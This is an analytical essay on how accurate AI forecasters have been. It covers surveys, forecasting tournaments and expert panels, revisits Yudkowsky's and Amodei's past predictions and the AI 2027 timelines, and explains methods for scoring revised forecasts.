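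## Whether people who expect AGI soon forecast worse

Surveys and tournaments have so far offered little support for the idea that people who expect AGI soon are worse at forecasting AI, though they don't show that such people are better either. Public figures choose what to predict, and reviewers choose which of those predictions to grade. Surveys and tournaments avoid much of this selection because everyone answers the same questions before anyone knows the outcome, and the organisers keep every answer, right or wrong. They also have enough participants to compare groups of forecasters. However, many of their AI questions are about scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do.

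### The AI Digest survey

The most direct evidence comes from AI Digest, a website that follows AI progress. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that asked where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, who could skip any question. Epoch AI analysed the results in a post it wrote with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

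Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% had professional or academic experience of AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected human-level machines by 2030 and 90% expected them by 2040. The survey defined these as machines that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI. Three-quarters of respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

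These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (research engineering, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
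| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its model o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25% by the company's own measurement. Only people who answered after the announcement knew about this result. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, so the 40% in the table combines two errors that nearly cancel.

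The largest error was on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the three companies' total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains only about two-fifths of the error. Respondents were probably more optimistic about AI progress than almost anyone else, yet they underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. They also expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did.

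Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast of a higher rating was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, though three ratings by one company are too few to show much.

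Some respondents gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. About 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks did contain it, which looks like excellent calibration, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did, which looks like overconfidence. Both percentages are weaker evidence than they would be if the hundreds of ranges were independent, because everyone was forecasting the same few numbers and a single surprise could make a large share of respondents wrong at once.

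### Shorter and longer timelines compared

Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. On the five benchmark questions, the first group scored −0.014 on average and the second scored +0.059. That gap is small compared with the spread of individual scores on the survey's leaderboard, which ran from around −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

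This result counts against the claim that people who expect AGI by 2030 are much worse at forecasting benchmark scores, but it doesn't prove that the groups were equally good. A 95% confidence interval for the gap, worked back from the 39%, runs from an advantage of about 0.24 for people with later dates to an advantage of about 0.09 for people with earlier ones.

The groups scored about the same, though people who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Suppose Anna, who expected the machines by then, predicted 50% on FrontierMath, and Ben, who expected them later, predicted 30%. The result was 40.7%, so Anna was off by 9.3 points and Ben by 10.7. At 55%, Anna would have been much closer, and at 25%, Ben would have been. The overall tie may therefore show only that progress in 2025 fell between the two groups' expectations. Epoch AI also raised the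 OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing its post, which favors those who predicted higher scores.

The survey mostly compared people who expected AGI very soon with people who expected it fairly soon. Since 90% of respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, only about a fifth of the group with later dates thought they would take longer than that. Many of the rest expected them within ten years, the usual standard for a short timeline.

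All of them had also volunteered. A sceptic who reads a newsletter about AI progress and fills in a forecasting survey probably follows the subject more closely than one who dismisses it. The believers who took part may likewise be more careful than those who announce dates in interviews. The tie is therefore weak evidence about public figures such as Musk or Zitron. But the survey does show that judging forecasters by their famous misses can lead people to underrate them. Ajeya Cotra, whose Bio Anchors report badly underestimated progress in algorithms, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who was wrong about gigawatt data centres, came 14th.

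Even a survey with more sceptics might fail to capture the main disagreement if its questions were only about benchmarks. Some people have long timelines because they expect scores to rise slowly, while others expect scores to rise quickly but doubt that this brings AGI much closer. Epoch AI says this is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. Someone with Erdil's view could predict all five scores perfectly and still expect AGI decades later than Lifland does.

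The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, with revenue as a possible exception. Revenue measures usefulness better than a benchmark does, but Epoch AI compared the two groups only on the benchmarks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second survey, which adds questions on how much AI speeds up research. Forecasts for that survey are due at the end of this month.

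### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with a longer horizon from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war, or superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run danger from AI. Participants had incentives to persuade one another, but after four months of discussion neither group had changed the other's views much.

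The tournament asked 172 questions. The Institute's report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scores the 38 that had resolved by the middle of 2025. Four of the outcomes concerned AI: scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension), and the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened:

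| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four outcomes. Together, the outcomes favour the experts by much less than the roughly 65 to one they would if they were independent, because all four depended on how fast language models improved. The true figure is perhaps not far above the two or four to one that each outcome gives by itself. On the gold medal, the experts' forecast was close to Christiano's 8%, and Yudkowsky's 16% was seven times the superforecasters' figure.

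The same thing had happened in a contest to forecast benchmark scores that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, with superforecasters from the platform Hypermind furthest off. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated.

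Across all 38 questions in the tournament, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. One reason may be that the experts also expected more from green technology, which improved more slowly than either group had predicted. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

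Forecasters who expected rapid change were therefore more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. An AI expert who did well on the four AI outcomes may have understood language models, or may just have expected a lot from their own field, as experts often do. Four related outcomes aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The choice of questions also favoured people who expect little to change. Many were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. The average participant did not beat the simple rule of assuming no change or that of extending the current trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend. Educated members of the public did worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the participants' median.

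The Institute also checked whether accuracy was related to fear of extinction. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the tournament gives no reason to think that people who fear extinction are better or worse forecasters. This is not a direct test of how well worried people forecast AI, because the accuracy scores also cover climate, weapons and energy. Accuracy over three years also may not indicate accuracy about 2100.

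A more direct test comes in 2030, when another set of questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99/0.91). The experts thought early AGI more likely than the superforecasters did, though still unlikely, and they were less wrong about AI benchmarks. If believing in early AGI made people worse forecasters, one would expect the opposite.

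### The Institute's expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel every month. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes the panel as more than 330 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry, plus 60 superforecasters. The Institute publishes each group's median answers, so readers can compare the groups repeatedly as questions resolve.

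One of the clearest misses so far was on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% a few weeks later, soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

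The test had only 15 problems, though, so a score of 14% means about two correct answers and 33% means five. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those AI had already solved. Todd, a member of the panel, gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, or eight problems. The experts' forecast was too low on either figure, but with so few problems, the size of the error is a poor measure of how badly they misjudged AI.

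The panel also forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. When a later survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, that was already within the range of the median forecasts, with more than seven months left in the year.

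The experts' median answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months, but the median expert didn't expect the horizon to reach eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so each doubling after 2026 would take at least 29 months. The two medians may not describe any one person's view, and some panellists may have had reasons to expect a sudden slowdown. But it looks as though many extended the recent trend for a few months and then relied on a general sense that AI progress takes years.

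Superforecasters expected the eight-hour horizon in 2028, two years earlier than the experts. Their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, was also slightly earlier, at 2047 compared with the experts' 2050. The panel defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Superforecasters underestimated AI by more than the experts did in the 2022 tournament, but they have since changed their minds faster. On a ten-point scale of how important AI will be by 2040, they had raised their average estimate by 0.39 in nine months, and the experts had raised theirs by 0.20.

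Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, predicted as a panellist a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. This was higher than most of the panel predicted, but the best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Of the five forecasts he checked, two fell outside his stated ranges, both because he had expected too little. He also forecast that the leading companies' revenue would be $225 billion at the end of 2026, which he thinks may turn out too high. The AI Digest respondents underestimated revenue a year earlier, so people with short timelines don't consistently overestimate or underestimate it.

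The Institute says it wants to learn what the panel's most accurate members believe about other topics. It could test the link between timelines and accuracy by comparing panel members' dates for AGI with their scores. The panel includes many more sceptics than the AI Digest survey did.

### Older surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and the earliest forecasts it collected are some of the oldest that anyone can check in bulk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the third survey, from 2023. In the first, machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would pass various milestones, including many narrow tasks such as playing a particular game or writing a certain kind of text.

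Levermore (2023) scored the median answers on those narrow tasks in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The Brier score was 0.21, which he considers fairly good. It was 0.19 before he changed his mind about whether AI had passed two milestones, one of them on the video game StarCraft. When he shuffled the researchers' dates among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers seem to have had some idea of which abilities would come first. AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

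The score is only a modest improvement on always saying 50%. But Levermore used the probabilities researchers gave for particular years without estimating how they would have risen in between, which made the forecasts look more cautious than they were. He also warns that he worked quickly and that some of his verdicts were subjective. Because he scored only the median answers, his result can't show whether researchers who expected human-level AI early did better or worse than their colleagues.

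AI Impacts' December 2024 survey may turn out to have missed by much more. Todd reports that the median estimate among more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, which could take several years. If the proof holds up, Todd's own forecast of 7% by December 2027 would get a log score of −2.66. The researchers' median can't be given a log score because it is a date rather than a probability.

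## Forecasts that were disowned, revised or reinterpreted

Surveys and tournaments record each answer as the forecaster gave it. Public figures often change theirs later, and reviewers then have to decide which version counts. A forecaster can retract an old forecast, update it on new evidence, say that it meant something else, or say that it was right except for the date. Each of these calls for a different test:

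| What the forecaster does | Test | Effect on the old forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Retracts it | Have they explained the mistake and changed how they forecast? | It still counts for the time they held it |
| Updates it | Can they name new evidence, and would the opposite evidence have moved them the other way? | It stops counting on the day of the update |
| Says it meant something else | Would a careful reader have understood it that way when it came out? | If not, the ordinary reading counts |
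| Says it was right except for the date | Have they given a new date? | It counts as a miss, and the new date is a new forecast |

### How experts defend failed predictions

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on politics and economics for about two decades. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he described seven ways they defended failed predictions. Some said that the forecast's conditions had not been met, that an outside shock had intervened, that the event had almost happened, or that they were wrong only about the timing. Others said that politics is too unpredictable for one miss to matter, that theirs was the right mistake to make because the opposite error would have been worse, or that something unlikely had simply happened.

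Any of these defences can be true, but Tetlock was suspicious because experts used them selectively. Experts whose predictions had failed found them much more convincing than those whose predictions had come true, and people who had been right seldom said that they had almost been wrong. A fair reviewer who gives some credit for near misses should also deduct some for narrow successes, including Yudkowsky's Olympiad bet, which he might have lost in a year with harder problems.

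The defence that a forecast was right except for its date needs the most care in forecasts about AI. If Anna predicts human-level AI in 2026, Ben predicts it in 2060 and it arrives in 2045, both can use this defence. Few people in this debate doubt that AI will keep improving, so most of the information in a forecast is its date.

### Yudkowsky's forecasts before 2002

When he was about twenty, Yudkowsky feared AI less than nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. In 1999 he guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010", and he believed that Eric Drexler, its best-known advocate, expected it in about 2013.

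In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance that it would do so between 2007 and 2015, with a median of 2012. He added that recent breakthroughs and investments might have brought the median forward to "2010, or earlier". These dates assumed that progress continued at its current rate and that nobody built a smarter-than-human AI first. On the same assumptions he expected AI in 2020, too late to help, so his projection ended "with the world being destroyed by nanotechnological weapons". He therefore wanted to build an AI by 2010, preferably by 2005, and proposed founding an institute to do it.

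Nobody has built nanotechnology of this kind. If Yudkowsky put half of his remaining 5% after 2020, he gave a probability of 2.5% to what happened, which earns a Brier score of 0.95 and a log score of −3.69. Someone who had said 50% would have given that outcome twenty times the probability he did.

His forecast of destruction has not failed in the same way, because it depended on nanotechnology arriving. He was also less sure of it than the line about the world being destroyed suggests. Further on, he wrote that he was "really not sure" how things would turn out, though he thought most people would probably become casualties and saw a significant chance of human extinction.

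Yudkowsky's reasons for his forecast changed during 1999. In January, he told a mailing list in *Re: Major Technologies* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that someone would "reduce the Earth to grey goo", meaning that self-copying machines would consume everything. By November, in *Re: NANO: Custom molecules (gulp!)*, he thought any half-sane designer could prevent that, and feared a war fought with nanotechnology instead. He had been reading about the two world wars, so this may have been an honest correction. Still, his conclusion stayed the same when his argument changed, which raises the question of how much it depended on the argument.

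Yudkowsky's dates for AI moved earlier. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a 1996 essay in which he calculated that a singularity, the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, would happen in 2021. In 2001 the new Singularity Institute's "best guess" was that its AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". In a message from early that year, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky said he had changed an estimate because he now thought a human-level mind needed three or four orders of magnitude less computing power, and because nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected. He explained the update as a forecaster should, but it moved him further from what happened.

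Another of Yudkowsky's revisions may also have made his forecast less accurate. In the original plan, he argued that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, so building one would take a whole industry. After the institute opened in July 2000, he added a note that a private team might do it with fewer resources. Developing AI has since taken an industry, though it has also used far more computing power than he thought necessary.

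### The retraction

On his website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky, and says that he doesn't share that person's opinions. This is a retraction, but it doesn't explain what went wrong with the forecasts.

He came closer to explaining in a 2021 dialogue, where he quotes a "teenaged futurist" who in 1999 thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to transcend humanity, and expected a nanotechnological war before 2015. One character complains that the young man gave no probability distribution. Another, called Eliezer, replies that in 1999 "almost nobody is putting probability distributions on things", and adds that being plainly wrong helped the young man notice his mistake.

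Yudkowsky was one of the exceptions, at least on nanotechnology. *The Plan to Singularity* gives a distribution for it, and elsewhere in the document he wrote that people should express beliefs as curves and probabilities instead of certainties. He knew the technique, but his distribution was much too narrow and the forecast missed.

### Garfinkel's case that the old forecasts still count

In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to die and could at best "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, responded that people should be wary of adopting this estimate just because it was Yudkowsky's. Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, put most weight on the forecasts from 1999 and 2001. On nanotechnology, his argument runs roughly as follows:

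1. The old forecast resembles the new one. In both cases Yudkowsky was unusually confident that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone.
2. He had thought about it a lot, belonged to the community that discussed it, and founded his institute partly because of it.
3. Twenty is not all that young, and the way people think in their early twenties helps predict how they will think later.
4. He hasn't publicly taken the mistake into account. When he wrote about his early errors, he mostly discussed why he had been slow to see that AI itself was dangerous. It is also unclear when he stopped believing the nanotechnology forecast.
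5. The forecast is therefore evidence that he tends to express dramatic views with too much confidence.

Garfinkel concluded that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He said he was not arguing that the risk was small.

Yudkowsky was an outlier compared with the general public, but his median date for nanotechnology was only a few years earlier than Drexler's. He also hoped that AI would save the world from nanotechnology, which is nearly the reverse of his present view. In November 1999 another member of a mailing list he belonged to wrote that he was more than 99% sure that a fully rational AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky replied by asking who was more likely to be totally wrong about a controversial question, someone claiming 70% confidence or someone claiming 99%. By 2022 Yudkowsky was close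 to the other member's position himself.

That reversal can support either side. It shows that he can abandon a belief he had built his career on, which few people do, but also that he has been very confident about two quite different catastrophes.

### Age, hedging and selection

One critic of Garfinkel's post compared the nanotechnology forecast to an embarrassing high-school essay, and said that anyone could find worse opinions by looking far enough back in other people's lives. Garfinkel replied that few people of that age conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then start an organisation to deal with it. Garfinkel's reply is more convincing, because the forecast came from long and serious work. But his only evidence that the habits behind such a forecast last was his general impression of people in their early twenties, and more than twenty years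 had passed.

The objection about wording is stronger. Garfinkel quoted the 2001 forecast without the next sentence, in which the institute called it "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. The critic thought the range from 2005 to 2020 sounded more like a 70% interval than a 90% one. If the rest of the probability fell after 2020, a 70% interval has a Brier score of 0.49 and a 90% interval has 0.81. The forecast missed either way, but at 70% it was no worse than many others from the time. This defence doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast, because he stated the 95% himself.

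Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. Choosing examples this way can make failures much weaker evidence of overconfidence. Suppose one forecaster is well calibrated and another is overconfident, with 90% forecasts that come true only 60% of the time. If each made only two independent 90% forecasts, the well-calibrated forecaster would get both wrong 1% of the time and the overconfident one 16% of the time, so two failures would favour overconfidence by 16 to one. If each made 20 such forecasts and a critic looked for two failures, the critic would find them 61% of the time for the well-calibrated forecaster and almost always for the other, so finding them would favour overconfidence by only 1.6 to one.

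The strength of Garfinkel's evidence therefore depends on how many forecasts he had to choose from. He originally planned to argue that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. That would have left him few examples to choose from, since nobody has many beliefs of that kind. He later explained that he dropped the claim because he wasn't sure he could defend it, and instead described the examples as cherry-picked.

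The same search would turn up failures by Yudkowsky's opponents. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about the future of AI, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement writing a program smart enough to improve itself. Garfinkel thinks progress since then fits Hanson's side better, because it has needed huge amounts of computing power and data. But Garfinkel also notes that Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by entering facts by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Another critic argued that anyone who does original work will have a mixed record, and that people who look better have mostly avoided making large claims.

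Garfinkel listed the 2008 debate among his more disputable examples, along with Yudkowsky's confidence in early arguments for AI risk. The first critic objected that Yudkowsky still believes most of what Garfinkel criticised in those examples, so it makes no sense to accuse him of not admitting those mistakes. The objection is right but applies only to the disputed examples, because Yudkowsky agrees that the forecasts from 1999 and 2001 were wrong.

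After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that he should have either defended his conclusion about deference properly or presented the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He said that not explaining how he chose the examples was a significant oversight, and that he might remove one about the theory of rational choice. He stood by his claim that Yudkowsky's record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

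Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast deserves some weight because he gave explicit probabilities and acted on them, but it is weak evidence on its own. The ratio of twenty to one measures how bad the forecast was in 1999 and is little guide to how reliable he is now. His explanation of what he learned would be more useful evidence, but the one he has given doesn't quite match what he wrote at the time.

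### Whether AI 2027 predicted 2027

The AI 2027 team has never disowned its scenario, but people disagree about what the team predicted. In the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI rapidly improves itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 since the project began the previous summer. The team kept 2027 in the story because it was still Kokotajlo's modal (single most likely) year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as the 80th percentile for speed, meaning about a 20% chance that events would move at least that fast.

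A forecast can have a mode of 2027 and a median of 2028. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to 2026 or earlier, 22% to 2027, 18% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the other 33% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2028. This forecaster gives the event only a 37% chance of happening by the end of 2027, so they should expect it not to happen by then.

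One of the story's authors later explained that they had partly chosen whatever seemed most likely at each point, while adjusting the whole to make it plausible. Other forecasters pointed out that a chain of most likely steps can take much less time than the most likely total. Suppose a project has three independent steps, and each has a 50% chance of taking 6 months, a 30% chance of taking 12 and a 20% chance of taking 24. A story that always picks the likeliest duration finishes in 18 months. Yet the most likely total is 24 months and the median is 36, because delays can be much longer than any time saved by finishing a step early.

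Alexander said on the day AI 2027 was published that 2027 was not the team's median, so the team did not invent this explanation later. Critics who treat the scenario as a firm prediction of superintelligence in 2027 are scoring a forecast nobody on the team made. But the team chose a title that suggests an earlier date than they believed, and 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when work began.

### Later, then earlier again

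Kokotajlo's stated medians have since moved in both directions:

| When he held it | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 |
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |

By the team's definition, an automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The rows do not all describe the same event, so the last two are the clearest evidence of a change of mind. They show the date moving about a year and a half earlier in a few months. Lifland's date moved by a similar amount.

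Medians tend to move later even if a forecaster learns nothing except that the event hasn't happened. If the forecaster in the example above reaches the end of 2026 without an intelligence explosion, the 15% for 2026 or earlier is redistributed over later years in proportion to their existing probabilities. The 22% for 2027 becomes 26%, and the 18% for 2028 becomes 21%. The median moves from 2028 to 2029, so a one-year delay over that period would need no other explanation.

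Kokotajlo's median moved by about two years in the seven months after publication, more than the passage of time alone would explain. He said in November 2025 that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, which matches the grading his team later published. In April 2026 the team moved its dates earlier, partly because AI systems' time horizons had been growing faster than it had assumed. Both changes pass the test for an update because Kokotajlo gave a reason for each, one supporting later dates and the other earlier dates.

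Kokotajlo has moved his forecast both later and earlier, which also counts against the common complaint that people with short timelines always postpone the date as it approaches. A critic could still say that he was reacting to noise, since his forecast moved later and then earlier within a year. One reversal is too little evidence to tell, and published medians don't show whether he became more certain along the way.

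### Ninety per cent of the code

At the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He added that programmers would still have to decide what the software should do. The deadline for the 90% forecast was 10 September 2025. Whether it came true depends on what people count, because he didn't say whose code he meant.

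If he meant all code, whether written by people or machines, he was wrong. In April 2025 Google's chief executive said that well over 30% of the company's new code involved AI suggestions that its programmers had accepted. Microsoft's chief executive put the share in his company's code at perhaps 20–30%. Even if both figures had doubled by September, they would have been well short of 90%, and these companies were using AI more eagerly than most.

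In October 2025 Amodei defended the forecast by saying it was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. He gave no count that outsiders could check. In January 2026 a spokesperson told Fortune that AI wrote between 70% and 90% of the code across Anthropic, and about 90% of the code for Claude Code, its programming tool. So the forecast had probably not come true for Anthropic as a whole by the deadline, though it may have for some teams.

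AI's share of the code can depend as much on how it is counted as on which company is measured. Suppose that in one week an AI drafts 900 lines and programmers write 100, so the AI has written 90% of the code. If the programmers then delete 700 of the AI's lines and none of their own, it has written 200 of the remaining 300, or 67%. If half of those 200 lines are tests and small scripts that nobody would have written by hand, excluding them lowers the AI's share to 50%.

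| Code counted | Verdict for September 2025 |
|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | Wrong |
| Code that Anthropic kept | Probably wrong |
| Everything AI drafted at Anthropic, including discarded lines | Could be right, but nobody has published a count |
| Code for some Anthropic teams | Probably right |

Amodei's defence fails the test for a reinterpretation. In March he was talking about programming in general and what AI would do to jobs, so a careful listener would not have taken "the code" to mean Anthropic's code. He could more plausibly say that he was right except for the date, since the share of code written by AI has clearly been rising. His forecast for September 2025 would still count as a miss, and he would need to give a new date and say whose code he means.

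Sceptics can also reinterpret their forecasts. Someone who predicted in March 2025 that AI would not write most of the code at any serious software company was wrong by January 2026, according to Anthropic's figures. They could reply that code doesn't count as written by AI if a person told it what to write and checked the result, but they needed to say so in the original forecast.

### Scoring each version for as long as it was held

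Reviewers can avoid most arguments about changed forecasts by doing what Metaculus does and scoring every version for as long as the forecaster held it. With the Brier score, the average is

Σ dᵢ(fᵢ − o)² / Σ dᵢ

where fᵢ is the probability in version i, dᵢ is the number of days the forecaster held it, and o is the outcome, 1 or 0.

Suppose Anna forecasts whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2027. She says 60% throughout 2025, 40% throughout 2026 and 10% throughout 2027, and it doesn't arrive. Her three forecasts score 0.36, 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.18. Her score would be 0.36 if a critic quoted only her first forecast, or 0.01 if an admirer quoted only her last. If she had stayed at 60% until the last week of 2027 and then switched to 10%, her average would still be 0.36.

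A forecast should count until its author publicly changes it, because otherwise people could later claim that they had quietly stopped believing it. A retraction ends the period over which the forecast is scored, but the days before it still count. If Yudkowsky dropped his nanotechnology forecast in 2002, it keeps its score of about 0.95 but covers only about three years of a career that now spans more than 25. When a forecaster redefines the event, the old wording keeps its own score and the new wording is scored separately from the day it appears.

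Later versions of a forecast have the advantage of being closer to the deadline, so reviewers should compare each one with other people's forecasts from the same time. Scoring also requires probabilities for a fixed question. Kokotajlo's medians show only that in 2024 he thought an intelligence explosion by the end of 2027 was at least as likely as not, and that in April 2025 he thought it was less likely than not. If his team published its probability for that deadline with each update, anyone could score the whole series on 1 January 2028.

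Under this rule, a forecaster who has changed their mind does best to say so immediately, because each day of delay gives more weight to a forecast they no longer believe.

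## Whether a good score makes a forecaster credible on AI doom

Someone who has published probabilities for years and scored well on them may seem the right person to ask about AI doom. The argument for trusting them has four steps:

1. Their good score comes from skill and not luck.
2. People who are good at forecasting the next few months are also good at forecasting the next few decades.
3. People who are good at forecasting elections and wars are also good at forecasting AI.
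4. Their probability of doom therefore deserves more weight than other people's.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a version of this argument. It prefers superforecasters' estimates of catastrophic risk to those of subject experts, which are mostly higher. The median superforecaster's estimate was at about the 15th to 20th percentile of the experts' estimates. One reason it gives is the two groups' track records, though it calls the evidence on them "scant". Another is that people with low estimates were better at predicting what others would forecast, but this shows that they understood other people's opinions, not necessarily the risk.

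### How many questions it takes to rule out luck

Suppose every event on a list has a true probability of 70%. Anna says 70% each time and Ben says 60%. When an event happens, Anna's Brier score is 0.09 and Ben's is 0.16, so she gains 0.07 on him. When it doesn't, she scores 0.49 and he scores 0.36, so she loses 0.13. Her average lead per question is

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

Anna's lead varies a lot from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. Over n independent questions, the standard error of her average lead is 0.092/√n. It takes about 340 questions for a lead of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. Even then, her actual lead would fall short of the threshold half the time. She would need about 760 questions to have an 84% chance of passing it. Even if Anna gives the correct probability on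 every question and Ben never does, he would be ahead after ten questions 35% of the time.

Larger differences show up sooner. If one forecaster states the true probability p and the other is off by d, the number of questions needed is

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

If Ben said 50% instead of 60%, 84 questions would be enough, and if he said 40%, 37 would do.

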